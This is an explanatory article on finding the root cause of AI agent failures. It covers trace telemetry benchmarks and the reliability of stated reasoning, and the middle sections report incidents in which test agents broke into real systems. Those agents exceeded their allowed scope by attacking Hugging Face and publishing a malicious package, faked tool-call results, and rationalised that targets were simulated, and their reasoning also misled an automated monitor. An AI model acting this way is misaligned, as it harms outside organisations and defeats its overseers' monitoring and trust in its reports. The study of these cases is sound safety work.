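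All five models again scored zero when they had only tool inputs, check results and statuses. These fields record the damage in detail but not the decision that caused it. A small selection of the other fields worked nearly as well as the full trace, which matters for deciding what to log.

### When more detail makes the diagnosis worse

Four of the five models named the right step at least as often after Zhu and Pu removed the tool inputs and state changes. With everything visible, Qwen 3.7 Max named the right step in 40.3% of the faulty runs. Without the tool inputs and state changes, every model scored at least 81.2%, so Qwen's accuracy at least doubled. Removing the links, check results or statuses also helped in some cases.

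More information can harm a diagnosis only through how the model uses it, because an ideal reader could ignore it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent that had to find the files relevant to a bug report. The study used 499 runs from 12 code repositories and kept the judging model and its scoring instructions fixed. Whenever the judging model could see later steps of a run, it moved the blame to later steps.

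He and colleagues explain this by writing out the quantity that a judge should be estimating. Let $A_t$ be the action at step $t$, $Y$ the final outcome, and $\tau_{1:t-1}$ the run before that step. The effect of replacing action $a$ with action $a'$ is

$$\theta_t(a,a')=\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{A_t=a'}-Y_{A_t=a}\mid\tau_{1:t-1}\right]$$

The expression conditions only on the earlier part of the run. Later steps depend partly on $A_t$ and partly on other things, such as how hard the task is. A hard task makes both a later slip and a final failure more likely, whatever happened at step $t$. A judge who considers the later slip and the failure together can easily mistake the task's difficulty for the effect of a particular step.

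A simpler reason may apply to the refund run. Once a judge reads that the payments agent requested a refund on order B, the failed check has an obvious explanation, and the judge may stop without finding out why the agent had order B.

Hiding the later steps does not reliably solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested a method that revealed the trace one step at a time and stopped when the model named a culprit. It found the right step in 16.7% of cases, compared with 28.1% when the model read the whole trace at once. Showing the steps one at a time had worked better on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suspect that their longer traces made the later prompts too long for the model to use well.

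*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents DuoTrace, a method that selects suspicious steps and gives the judge only those steps and their immediate surroundings. The judge has less to read, but the method depends on the step where the failure began looking suspicious. The memory lookup in the refund run finished normally and returned a valid reference, so the selection step could easily discard it.

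None of this justifies recording less, because an investigator can hide a recorded field and restore it later but can't recover one the system never stored.

### How far the zeros generalise

The zeros in TelemetrySuffBench come from faults designed to be invisible where they originate. If the memory had crashed instead of returning an outdated reference, its status would have been "error", and even the most minimal trace would have led an investigator to it. The results therefore apply to failures in which every step appears to work, and the benchmark does not show how common those are in practice.

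One generator produced all the runs in the main tests. Zhu and Pu repeated the second experiment on 216 new runs from the same generator. Accuracy with full traces changed by at most 4.9 points, and the scores of zero stayed at zero. This shows that the result wasn't due to chance in the first sample, but not that it holds for other kinds of fault. A smaller test with a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence without reconciling it, gave the same pattern for one model.

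Results on natural failures offer some support. When Zhu and Pu replaced the text in the TraceElephant traces with placeholders, all five models scored zero on both the step and the component. Guesses at the component should sometimes be right, so the models probably declined to answer or gave invalid answers, which the scoring counts as errors.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) covers 143 real agent traces in which people marked the errors. A GPT-4o judge received the name, status and attributes of each step. It came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of the traces and never named the exact step. Always choosing the middle of the trace found the exact step in 10% of information-retrieval tasks and 3% of coding tasks. This is weaker evidence about missing text, since attributes can contain anything from a token count to a full prompt,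 and the judge may just have been poor at the task.

The two views named after tracing standards need the most caution. Zhu and Pu built both from the same short list of generic fields, so they are in effect one test run twice. OpenInference is a set of conventions that extends OpenTelemetry for AI applications. Both standards also have fields for model replies, tool arguments and tool results, any of which could contain the wrong reference. Whether a team using either standard can find the origin of such a fault depends on which optional fields it records.

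### What tracing tools record by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI leave out prompts and replies by default. A developer who wants them can record the text directly on the spans, which suits low-traffic testing environments with no privacy obstacles, or store it separately, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production.

Separate storage lets a company restrict who reads customers' messages while letting more of its engineers see the timings, but it also creates a new way to lose evidence. If the text store deletes its contents after a week and the trace store keeps spans for a month, an investigator in the third week will find references to deleted text. As of April 2026, the conventions did not yet specify a common format for these references, so a tool that reads one team's traces may be unable to follow another team's links.

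The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they now have their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and notes that on 21 August they were still labelled as in development there and the repository had no official release.

Products that follow the conventions mostly leave the text of prompts and tool calls out of their telemetry by default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot in the editor VS Code. Once a developer turns on telemetry, Copilot exports model names, token counts and durations, but exporting prompts, tool arguments and tool results requires a separate setting.

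Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, exports no telemetry until the developer enables it. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes the exported data as "structural by default" and lists four settings that add text. One adds the user's prompts, another adds the arguments of tool calls, and a third adds the full inputs and outputs of tools, up to 60 KB. The fourth adds the complete requests to the model and its replies, including the whole conversation so far.

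A developer who turns on just one of these may still miss the fault. Suppose the shop had built its agents with this toolkit and made the memory and the register available as tools. With only the user's prompts, the trace would include the request for order A but not R-1. With only the tool arguments, it would show that the register received R-1 but not what the memory had returned, so an investigator couldn't rule out that the model had made the reference up. The full tool inputs and outputs would show that the memory returned R-1, but the investigator would still need the complete requests to the model to check whether the payments agent had received the customer's request.

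OpenInference, by contrast, records content by default. Arize AI, the company behind it, lists settings that hide prompts, replies, images and other content, all of which are off unless the developer changes them. A team that uses OpenInference's instrumentation with its default settings will therefore usually have the text that the benchmark's OpenInference view left out. When a developer does hide something, the tool inserts a fixed placeholder, so anyone reading the trace can tell hidden text from text that never existed. This avoids treating a gap as a normal value, but the hidden text is still unavailable as evidence.

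A placeholder also makes different values look the same. If a privacy filter replaces every customer reference with one word, R-1 and R-2 become identical, so a healthy run looks the same as a faulty one at the step where the memory returned one or the other. Chen and colleagues mention hashing sensitive fields as an alternative. A hash is a code calculated from the original value, and the same value always produces the same code. If the shop hashed each reference separately, an investigator could follow R-1's code from the memory to the register and see that it differed from R-2's, without reading either reference. Someone could still work out short references by hashing every possible one, unless the shop also used a secret key.

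A team that uses OpenTelemetry may still have traces that can't support a diagnosis, so the investigator has to find out which content settings were on during the failed run. Turning them on afterwards only adds content to later traces, so it can't recover what the memory returned in the failed run.

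## Stated reasoning as evidence of why an agent acted

Even a complete trace of the refund run would not show why the payments agent asked for a refund on order B despite its instructions to compare that order with the customer's request. The agent could have skipped the comparison, or noticed the mismatch and assumed that the customer had the wrong order number, and each failure needs a different fix.

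Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator would probably look there first. But if the payments agent had written "Order B matches the request", the investigator couldn't be sure that the agent had compared anything, because a model can write that sentence without making the comparison.

### Where an account of a motive comes from

A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is text that it generates before an action, one token at a time, just as it generates an answer. This text becomes part of the input for the action, so it can influence what the model does. But much of the model's computation never appears as text, and the written reasoning may leave out the factor that decided the action.

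Stated reasoning is more informative when the task requires the model to write it out. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it usually has to work through a long problem in writing, and its answer then depends on what it wrote. But a model can decide to carry on with a task without writing out its reasons, and any reason it does give may be a single sentence that the decision didn't depend on. A page of calculation is therefore better evidence of how a model reached a number than "this is only a test" is of why it went ahead.

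Reading a model's reasoning seems to help monitors predict its behaviour, on average. According to Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI's Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI ran 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can do this. Monitors did substantially better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. An investigator can't determine from this average whether to believe the reasoning in a particular run.

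Often the investigator has only a summary of the agent's reasoning, which some providers have another model write for customers. The summary can omit a doubt or make a muddled decision look orderly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example of a misleading summary. An agent attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had submitted malicious code under a description that made it look harmless. The model that summarised the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second model reviewed the summary and suggested that it might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Either account would have misled a reader, although neither contained a plain lie.

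An investigator can also ask the agent to explain itself by cutting off a saved transcript, adding a question, and letting the model continue. The answer is new text, so it may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a report of what drove the action. It also depends on the question. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to enter a real company's system, the model said yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. An investigator could therefore have reported a sincere mistake after asking only the first question, or a confession after asking both.

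The remaining source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Interpretability researchers try to work out which concepts these numbers represent, and Anthropic used two tools for this. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a paragraph, but the description can contain invented details. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word, so it only gives scores for single words. Both tools can pick up something the model didn't write, but the investigator then has to interpret the tool's output as well as the model's.

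### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to share a message board. About 1,200 of them used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

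OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first explanation, on 21 July, that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had sought test solutions in Hugging Face's database. That explanation fits what the agents did, since they searched private datasets that might have held solutions.

Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

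Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. An investigator who knew what the agents did and how the test was actually set up, but hadn't read their reasoning or messages, would have had little reason to suspect that this mistaken belief motivated them.

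The counts of stated motives are weaker evidence than they look. A model analysed the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most agents fit both explanations. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to check the model's classifications in detail.

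The agents' conduct is more persuasive. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, because they thought seeing it would disqualify a later attempt. Others risked failing their own tasks to send back information about the scorer. These actions make sense for agents worried about the scorer, but not for agents that only lacked an answer.

In its August report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve" the evaluations. That is true under either explanation, but it's too general to show what needs fixing. For example, keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that wanted to understand the scorer.

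In a check of between 10 and 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of the task. The transcripts are evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. In one transcript, an agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

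The agents could have written their reasoning to mislead a reader, but some evidence suggests they didn't. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning. A search of all the transcripts found no cases of agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer.

In this case, the reasoning was sometimes more reliable than the record of actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had successfully faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind. They looked for subtler fakes and found none, but those would also have been harder to detect.

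The investigators' understanding changed as they received more records. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had succeeded in faking tool calls until the third visit, when they had a much fuller set. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages and reasoning and which they had taken for a stage of a project, usually referred to an agent that organised much of the work.

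To check whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The team couldn't read this much material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. One instance of the model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted Greenblatt complaining that the AI analysis was "often missing key details", wrong or overconfident. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they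 aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't question the model or replay its runs under changed conditions. They could compare the agents' writing with their actions, but couldn't test whether an agent with different beliefs about the scorer would have stayed out of the attack.

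### Did Claude think it was in a simulation?

Anthropic could still run its models, and its investigation shows how much this matters. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models often wrote that what they saw was simulated, and Anthropic took this belief to be the reason they had attacked.

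In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It had also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search missed, but its detailed analysis covers the original three.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It could have been honestly mistaken, or it could have known the claim was false. Anthropic came to favour a third explanation, that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Its reasoning could contain the same sentences in all three cases.

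Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of all its actions. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

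This gap doesn't prove bias, because the copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access. A model that had read it should start out fairly sure that its surroundings are simulated. Suppose it is 99% sure, and each sign of reality is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After $n$ independent signs, the odds should be

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})}=99\times\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^{n}$$

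After one sign that its environment is real, the model should still be 91% sure that it is in a simulation, but after three it should be only 9% sure. A reasonable model could therefore dismiss one sign, but not a long series of them. It could keep dismissing them only if it assumed that the simulation copied the internet so closely that the signs were not evidence. That assumption needed checking, but Mythos 5 never tested it systematically.

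Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Evidence that the internet was real grew throughout, which makes the decline hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

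The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model's account of itself also depended partly on who would see it.

### Changing the stated reason

If a stated reason drove an action, removing the reason should change the action. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript shortly before a harmful step, replaying it, and counting how often the model still acted against outside systems.

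| Model | Reason it gave | What Anthropic added | Acted without the edit | Acted with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | A record showing that the business was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Same | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Same | An operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Technical details typical of a real system | About 45% | About 45% |

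Opus 4.7's stated reason passes this test. The model had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that didn't change its behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission did. With the notice in place, most of the remaining activity only involved reading pages or data. The model carelessly assumed it had permission and abandoned that assumption when questioned, but the assumption seems to have influenced the attack.

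Mythos 5's stated reason was a much worse guide to its behavior. The added details raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to about 88%, but it attacked about as often as before. An investigator who saw only the original reasoning would have expected far fewer attacks once the model doubted that the target was simulated.

Evidence that its targets were real could still change the model's behaviour, but only when that evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish. This pattern fits Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning combined with recklessness better than it fits an honest mistake or total indifference.

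In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 also seemed to continue partly because it was already acting, which a model would be unlikely to give as its reason. At different points in replays, Anthropic inserted the same reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

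The third incident involved an unnamed internal research model. Its transcript contains a reassuring scene in which the model recognises a real company's name, declares the company out of scope and stops. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would stop within 100 actions in

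$$1-0.945^{10}\approx 43\%$$

of runs. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. Either way, the one recorded run made stopping look much more dependable than it was.

This model's written reasoning clearly could affect what happened next. When Anthropic began the reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped in every replay. It never stopped when the opening statement was that the internet was simulated, and with a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of replays. These results show that the model acts on such a statement once it is there, but not why the model tends to write one statement rather than the other.

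Replays also have limits. They start partway through a run, so the model may simply be continuing behavior already in the transcript. In the longer replays, another model had to invent the tool results.

### What internal activity added

Anthropic used its two interpretability tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. When the model stated without hedging that its environment was simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences.

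The autoencoder gave a similar result. The model had explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, but for 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. Because the autoencoder might only be repeating nearby words, Anthropic counted a case only if the surrounding text neither used the word "real" nor questioned whether the environment was real.

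Anthropic applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, looking for descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Because the tool's output varies, an answer counted only if such descriptions covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five readings. Of the 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) qualified. Anthropic notes that even these may have an innocent explanation, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and the tool may only have described that text.

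Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model said it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable signal of rationalisation. For this model, Anthropic also checked a comparison group of answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal in them.

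That contrast would be convincing if the comparison group were large. If it consisted of the other 15 answers, the chance of finding no signals among them, even at the same underlying rate, would be

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{210}\right)^{15}\approx 48\%$$

so the absence of a signal would mean very little.

Anthropic calls the readings for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, which seems right. Most of the actions in which the model called its environment simulated showed no contrary signal. The readings do agree with the replays and the follow-up questions, so they add a little support to the diagnosis.

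Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is surprising, since the written reasoning had led the company to the wrong explanation in this investigation. The replays deserve more weight as evidence of what drove the attacks, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic also relied on other models to classify most of the text, and it has the most confidence in results that compare one condition with another, as the replays do. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

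### From a motive to its origin in training

Even a correct account of a model's motive doesn't explain why the model was prone to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That question was outside the scope of the work at OpenAI. Anthropic examined its training data and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

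Anthropic did find one likely contributor to the biased reasoning. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with more such tasks. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

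### When the reasoning persuades the reader

Anthropic also tested whether an automated monitor that reads transcripts afterwards for sabotage or recklessness would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results. With the reasoning included, the monitor had also treated the model's repeated claim that nothing was real as true.

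In the internal research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor probably flagged the transcript only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The tool calls and results alone raised no flags. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore have exposed the earlier incident but hidden this one. An investigator can avoid this trade-off by reading the actions first, writing down what they seem to show, and then reading the agent's explanation. If the explanation makes an alarming action look harmless, the investigator should look for support outside the agent's own text before accepting the explanation.

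## Why people and models stay confident when evidence is missing

An ambiguous record can lead to a wrong diagnosis when the engineer doesn't notice that it leaves the cause open. An engineer who realises that four different histories could have produced the shortened refund table can say so and look for the memory's own logs. The gap in the record and the engineer's failure to notice it need separate remedies, because better logging won't help an engineer who stops at the first plausible cause, and even a careful engineer can't recover a field that nobody stored.

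Psychologists have studied how well people notice missing information since the 1970s, and researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

### A fault tree with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start to test whether people notice missing causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, fuel, other engine problems, starting system, ignition and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw the full tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches.

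The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. If the students with shortened trees had taken full account of the gap, they would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that for the group without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, this category should have grown sixfold but only doubled:

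| Branches | Full tree | Shortened tree, with full allowance for the gap | Shortened tree, actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 53 | 53 | About 84 |
| Starting, ignition, mischief | 39 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 47 | About 16 |

The investigator in the planner example gave the unlisted memory service no probability. These students had a warning and a row for the missing causes, yet they moved only about a fifth of those causes' 39 failures into it. People who estimate the chance of "something we don't log" while looking at an incomplete list may therefore set it far too low. A team could instead estimate it from past incidents before anyone opens the trace.

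A second study gave the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in a later experiment, described in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still allowed too little for the missing branches.

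In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. Readers may struggle to think of causes they aren't shown, may file a cause under a visible branch because they are unsure where it belongs, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that difficulty thinking of unseen causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear categories could add to it. If that is right, giving engineers a list of every component the program can call will help more than telling them to keep an open mind.

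People also judged a branch of the tree to be more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split it into two. Instrumentation divides components unevenly too. If the refund tool emits a span for each of five database queries and the memory emits one span for everything it does, the tool takes up more of the trace for reasons unrelated to the fault. Engineers may not be misled as easily as the readers of a diagram, but the five spans still give them more opportunities to suspect the tool.

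In experiments, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. Even at odds of a million to one or more, people were wrong 10% of the time. Another group, who first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and only 83% of those answers were correct.

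Slovic and colleagues think a major reason for overconfidence is that people don't realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are. In one group of participants, 30% gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicides were more common than suicides, when suicides were in fact more common. Homicides may have been easier to recall. An engineer reading a trace can most easily recall the recorded steps.

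### Half the facts

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who, unlike the readers of the fault tree, had no warning that something might be missing. They recruited 1,261 Americans online to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school.

A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral fact. The other groups read only the neutral fact and the three arguments for one side. All groups rated their information as equally adequate, with a difference of 0.00 between the control group and the others on a scale from 0 to 1. They also felt about equally able to make a competent decision, with every group averaging 0.80 or 0.81.

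In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. Most people in each group expected the majority of others to agree with them.

People with half the facts were also more confident than the control group (71 out of 100 compared with 65), probably because their facts all supported the same conclusion, while the control group had to weigh opposing arguments. The shortened refund table is similarly one-sided, because nothing in it counts against blaming the tool.

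Half of the people with partial information then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that most of them would keep their first recommendation. About two-thirds did, but enough switched that, overall, these groups recommended merging about as often as the control group, so the missing facts had caused most of the disagreement. The readers' confidence fell from 71 to 67.

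The published experiment replicated a smaller one with similar results. It has clear limits, which Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge. Readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing, the selection of facts was completely one-sided, and the school was imaginary, so nobody had a stake in it. The British Psychological Society's summary suggests testing topics that people already know well or feel strongly about. An engineer who built the agent might notice a missing memory lookup that a stranger would not, but might also be slower to give up a first diagnosis, especially one that blames another team's component.

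### Models and undecidable records

Zhu and Pu tested more directly whether language models can detect that a record doesn't determine the cause. They had pairs of failed runs with different origins but byte-identical records, so the evidence couldn't support any single answer. They used 72 of these pairs and explicitly told five models to abstain if the evidence didn't determine one origin.

Each pair came in two undecidable versions. The sparse version kept as few groups of fields as possible. The rich version kept as many as possible while the two records remained identical, which should mean everything except the decision content. No model named an origin with the sparse records. With the rich records, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

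Both versions left the same two origins open, so a model that recognised the ambiguity would have abstained equally often on each. Four of the models, and to a small extent Claude Opus 5, seem to have abstained on the sparse version partly because it contained so little. A long, detailed trace that omits the one field that matters is more dangerous than an almost empty one, because anyone can see that an almost empty trace is inadequate.

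The extra detail shouldn't have changed anything. As with the planner and the memory service, a detail changes the odds between two causes only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Every detail in Zhu and Pu's pairs is equally likely under both origins, so adding more such details would not change the odds.

Suppose the shop can't tell whether the memory returned R-1 or the support agent wrote R-1 by mistake. The shop then recovers the register's full list, the exact refund request and the text of the final check. The engineer can now explain precisely how R-1 led to a refund on order B, and the explanation fits every recorded fact. But it fits equally well whichever component introduced R-1, since the new details only fill in the part of the account that nobody disputed. Because so much of the account checks out, the engineer can easily become more confident in all of it,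 including the first step.

Extra detail also gives a model something to name, as the tool details did in Zhu and Pu's first experiment. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects matters more inside a model. The rich undecidable records also aren't matched in every surface feature with the rich records that do determine an origin, so a model that abstained on the undecidable ones may have reacted to something other than the ambiguity.

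### Asking for the rival causes

Zhu and Pu also tried three other instructions. Two of them, a light rewording and a demand for evidence that distinguished one origin from the others, had mixed effects. The third, which asked the model to eliminate the alternative origins before answering, helped the most, but only for some models. The table also shows how often a model abstained needlessly, declining to answer even though the rich record determined the origin.

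| Model | Unsupported answers, plain instruction | Unsupported answers, eliminating rivals | Needless abstention, plain instruction | Needless abstention, eliminating rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

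Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how many undecidable failures a team has. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it prevented 30.6 unsupported answers per 100 undecidable cases and caused 9.7 needless abstentions per 100 decidable ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, the instruction pays off when the undecidable share $u$ satisfies

$$30.6\,u>9.7\,(1-u),\qquad\text{so}\quad u>24\%$$

For GPT-5.5 the threshold is only about 8%. Both thresholds would be lower if an unsupported diagnosis that sends engineers to rewrite the wrong component counted as a worse error than a needless request for more logs, as it usually would for a team. A cautious model can also decline to answer when the evidence is sufficient and answer when it isn't. With the plain instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer a quarter of the decidable cases and still named an origin in almost half of the undecidable ones.

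The instruction to argue against the alternatives lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall score from 38.0% to 25.9% and Qwen 3.7 Max's from 38.9% to 26.6%. Zhu and Pu's score counts correct origins on decidable records and correct abstentions on undecidable ones. The sparse undecidable records made up a quarter of all cases, and neither model named an origin for any of them. If those answers were all proper abstentions, they account for 25 points of each score, and the two models' accuracy on decidable records fell from more than a quarter to about 2% or 3%. The instruction seems to have led the models to reject the correct origin on decidable records without leading them to treat those records as undecidable.

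On a new set of runs, the instruction reduced unsupported answers for all of the five models except Qwen, but it increased needless abstention for three. A team that wants to use the instruction would have to test it on its own model, with records it knows lack the evidence for a diagnosis. The team can easily make such records by taking old, solved cases and deleting the field that settled each one.

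### Correct diagnoses without the evidence

An investigator can also have too little evidence because they stopped collecting it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced 754 faults into Online Boutique and Train Ticket, the online shop and booking system that Pham and colleagues used. They saved what the diagnostic tools returned during each failure. An agent chooses which logs, settings, alerts or source files to request, and receives the saved response. Wang and colleagues kept a case only if these responses contained everything needed for the diagnosis, so an agent that lacked evidence at the end hadn't requested it.

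For each case, annotators listed the facts needed to establish the cause, about three on average, and the different ways to find them. GPT-5, a 2025 model, named the right component and fault in 68% of cases on both systems. But in 33.1% of all cases on Online Boutique and 29.4% on Train Ticket, it was right without having collected the necessary facts, which is almost half of its correct diagnoses. It could have kept investigating, since it used an average of about six or seven of the 20 steps it was allowed.

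The annotators might have overlooked good evidence for some of these diagnoses, so Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between causes that its observations hadn't ruled out. Only five had reached the answer by a valid route missing from the annotations.

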